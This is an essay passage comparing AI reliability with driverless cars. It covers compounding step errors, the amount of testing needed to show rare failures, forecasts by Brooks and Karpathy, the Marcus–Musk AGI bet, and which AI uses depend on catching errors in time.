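A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.99%, 99% of the time. A system that looks excellent in a short demonstration may therefore be useless for a long task. The large gap between models' 50% and 80% time horizons reflects a similar problem.

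Rare failures are also hard to study. If a car fails once every 100 miles, its engineers see 100 failures in a 10,000-mile test. When the rate drops to one failure every million miles, they have to drive 100 million miles to see as many. The remaining failures tend to come from unusual situations, and fixing one may not prevent the next.

Finally, proving that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. Suppose a developer wants to show that a system fails less than once in N trials. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in N, the chance of n trials without a failure would be

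(1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/N)

If a car fails once every N miles on average, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−n/N). To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less often than this, the test must cover enough failure-free miles for that chance to fall to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, n has to be about 3N. Each tenfold improvement in reliability therefore takes ten times as much testing to prove.

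In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this rule to fatal crashes. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

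Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but the rule requires that there be no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. The evidence on crashes with injuries is already strong because they are far more common.

Simulation can help with the rarest cases. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who had started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. But a simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about what everyone else on the road would have done.

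### From driving to general intelligence

Brooks argued in 2019 that AGI can't arrive before cars that drive themselves anywhere, because an AI with human-level general intelligence could drive at least as well as a person. Urmson, by then head of another self-driving company, had said that driverless cars would phase in over the next 30 to 50 years. If Urmson was right, AGI was at least 30 years away. Brooks thought it was much further off, and was using 2300 as the date in his talks.

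The logic holds for definitions of AGI that include everything a person can do, but not for one like Ethan Mollick's, which covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. Urmson's range of 30 to 50 years is also a poor estimate of when the technology would work. As a reader of Brooks's post pointed out, Urmson expected small services within five years, then decades of gradual expansion. Brooks replied that the range referred to Level 5. But if much of that time is for building cars and adapting roads, the range doesn't set a minimum time for developing a capable program.

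Brooks's predictions about driverless cars themselves were accurate. When Musk promised the million robotaxis, Brooks correctly predicted that at the end of 2020 there would be no Tesla taxis on ordinary streets that were open to the public and had no safety driver. He also rejected the idea that the industry would have tens of thousands of cars without safety drivers by 2021, and it didn't.

Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving team, makes a more modest comparison. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, such as from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. He recalled a nearly flawless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, years before the public could take one. He expects AI agents to go through a similar process and put AGI about a decade away. His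 argument assumes only that useful work requires reliability that demonstrations don't test, so it applies whether or not AGI includes driving.

Driverless cars took a long time to go from demonstration to service, but how long depends on which demonstration one starts from. Brooks was present in 1987 when the engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a car had driven itself on a German autobahn at 90 kilometres an hour. Waymo's public service in Phoenix came 33 years after that announcement and about six years after Karpathy's ride. The analogy is therefore a good reason to expect a delay after an impressive AI demonstration, but it can't be used to predict how long the delay will be.

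### The bet that Marcus offered Musk

In 2022 Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts soon raised the total to $500,000, according to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Wadhwa and Marcus cited the robotaxis Musk had promised but not delivered as a reason to doubt his date, along with a Tesla that had recently crashed into a parked jet while driving itself to its owner. Musk had not answered when they wrote.

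Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis set five tests, and AI would have to pass at least three:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is happening, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
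- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that software can verify.

The bet would still be open if Musk had taken it. The proof test looks closest to being passed because AI has recently produced many proofs in Lean, although passing would require converting proofs that other people choose. The coding test looks further off. Zhao and colleagues found that agents' large programs often failed hidden tests after passing the visible ones, and being "bug-free" is a stricter standard than passing any test suite. The cooking test requires a robot that can deal with unfamiliar cupboards and hot pans. Musk's side would therefore probably have to win on films, novels and proofs. Current models can discuss films and novels well, so the result might depend on how many mistakes the judges thought "reliably" allowed.

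That would be a dispute about reliability, as with driverless cars, rather than about whether AI can do the task at all. The bet is still much better than most AGI forecasts, because its tests are specified in advance and one brilliant result isn't enough to decide it.

### Three replies to the analogy

One reply is that much of the work people give to AI tolerates errors or allows someone to check for them. If a check catches nine out of ten errors made by the system that gets 99% of steps right, and the system corrects them, its effective rate is 99.9%, and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%. An AI that writes software can run tests and try again, whereas a car can't repeat a left turn that went wrong. This reply is strong wherever a good check exists, but a check by the same model may miss the errors that the model tends to make. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues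 studied also had no quick way to learn that they had given up on an idea too soon.

Another reply is that software spreads faster than vehicles. A company can release a new model to millions of customers in a day, but a taxi operator has to build cars, map streets and get permits. Waymo's growth shows the difficulty. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reported that its weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026. In October 2026 they were a little over 500,000. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than forecasters expected, which suggests that software avoids some of these limits, but employers still have to reorganise work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Quick distribution also doesn't make a model reliable, so this reply answers the part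 of the analogy about adoption better than the part about nines.

The third reply is that driverless taxis did arrive. By 2020, the missed promises were good reason to doubt the next early date, but anyone who concluded from them that the technology would never work was wrong. The taxis arrived late, in limited areas and with some human help. Waymo's cars can still request information from a remote worker in a confusing situation, though they don't need anyone to watch the road. AI companies could make similar progress by starting with narrow jobs, learning from failures and gradually taking on more. That would be a real success, but closer to Level 4 than Level 5.

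### Which uses of AI resemble driving

Whether an AI system needs the reliability of a driverless car depends mainly on what an error costs and whether someone can catch it first. A simple way to estimate the value of giving it a task is

V = p·b − c − (1 − p)·u·L

where p is the chance of success, b is the benefit of success, c is the cost of checking, u is the share of failures that the check misses and L is the loss from each missed failure.

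Some invented figures show why a model with a mediocre success rate can be profitable in an office while a car that completes 99.9% of trips without a failure is not fit for the road. Suppose a programming task is worth $100, a check costs $20 and misses 5% of failures, and each missed failure costs $500. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time is then worth $55 per task, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $17.50. Suppose also that a taxi ride is worth $15, nobody can check the car's decisions in time, and a failure costs $1 million. The ride is worth offering only if the car fails less than about once in 67,000 trips.

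| Use of AI | Can someone catch an error in time? | Loss from a missed error | Resemblance to driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | Almost always | Usually small | Slight |
| Drafts that an expert reads | Usually | Usually small | Slight |
| Code with tests and human review | Often | Varies widely | Partial |
| Open-ended research | Often only much later | Wasted work or false conclusions | Partial |
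| Medical advice without a clinician | Seldom | Possibly a life | Close |
| Agents that make payments or change live systems without approval | Seldom | Possibly very large | Close |
| Robots working near people | Seldom | Injury | Close |

A use of AI can move down this table even if the model doesn't change. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as AI wrote more of the code. Coding becomes more like driving when nobody reads a code change and the tests miss a fault in it, because customers are then the first to find the fault.

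Human supervision can also be weaker than it looks. IIHS warns that people's attention flags because watching a Level 2 car is monotonous, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Someone who approves an AI agent's work all day is in much the same position, especially if the agent is right 98 times out of 100. People can therefore become worse at supervising AI as it becomes more reliable, at least until it is good enough to work without them.

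Most jobs combine both kinds of task. A pharmacist might let AI draft letters and summarise research long before letting it fill prescriptions alone. The analogy with driving is therefore more useful for predicting when an employer could safely leave a whole job to AI than for predicting when AI will help with it.
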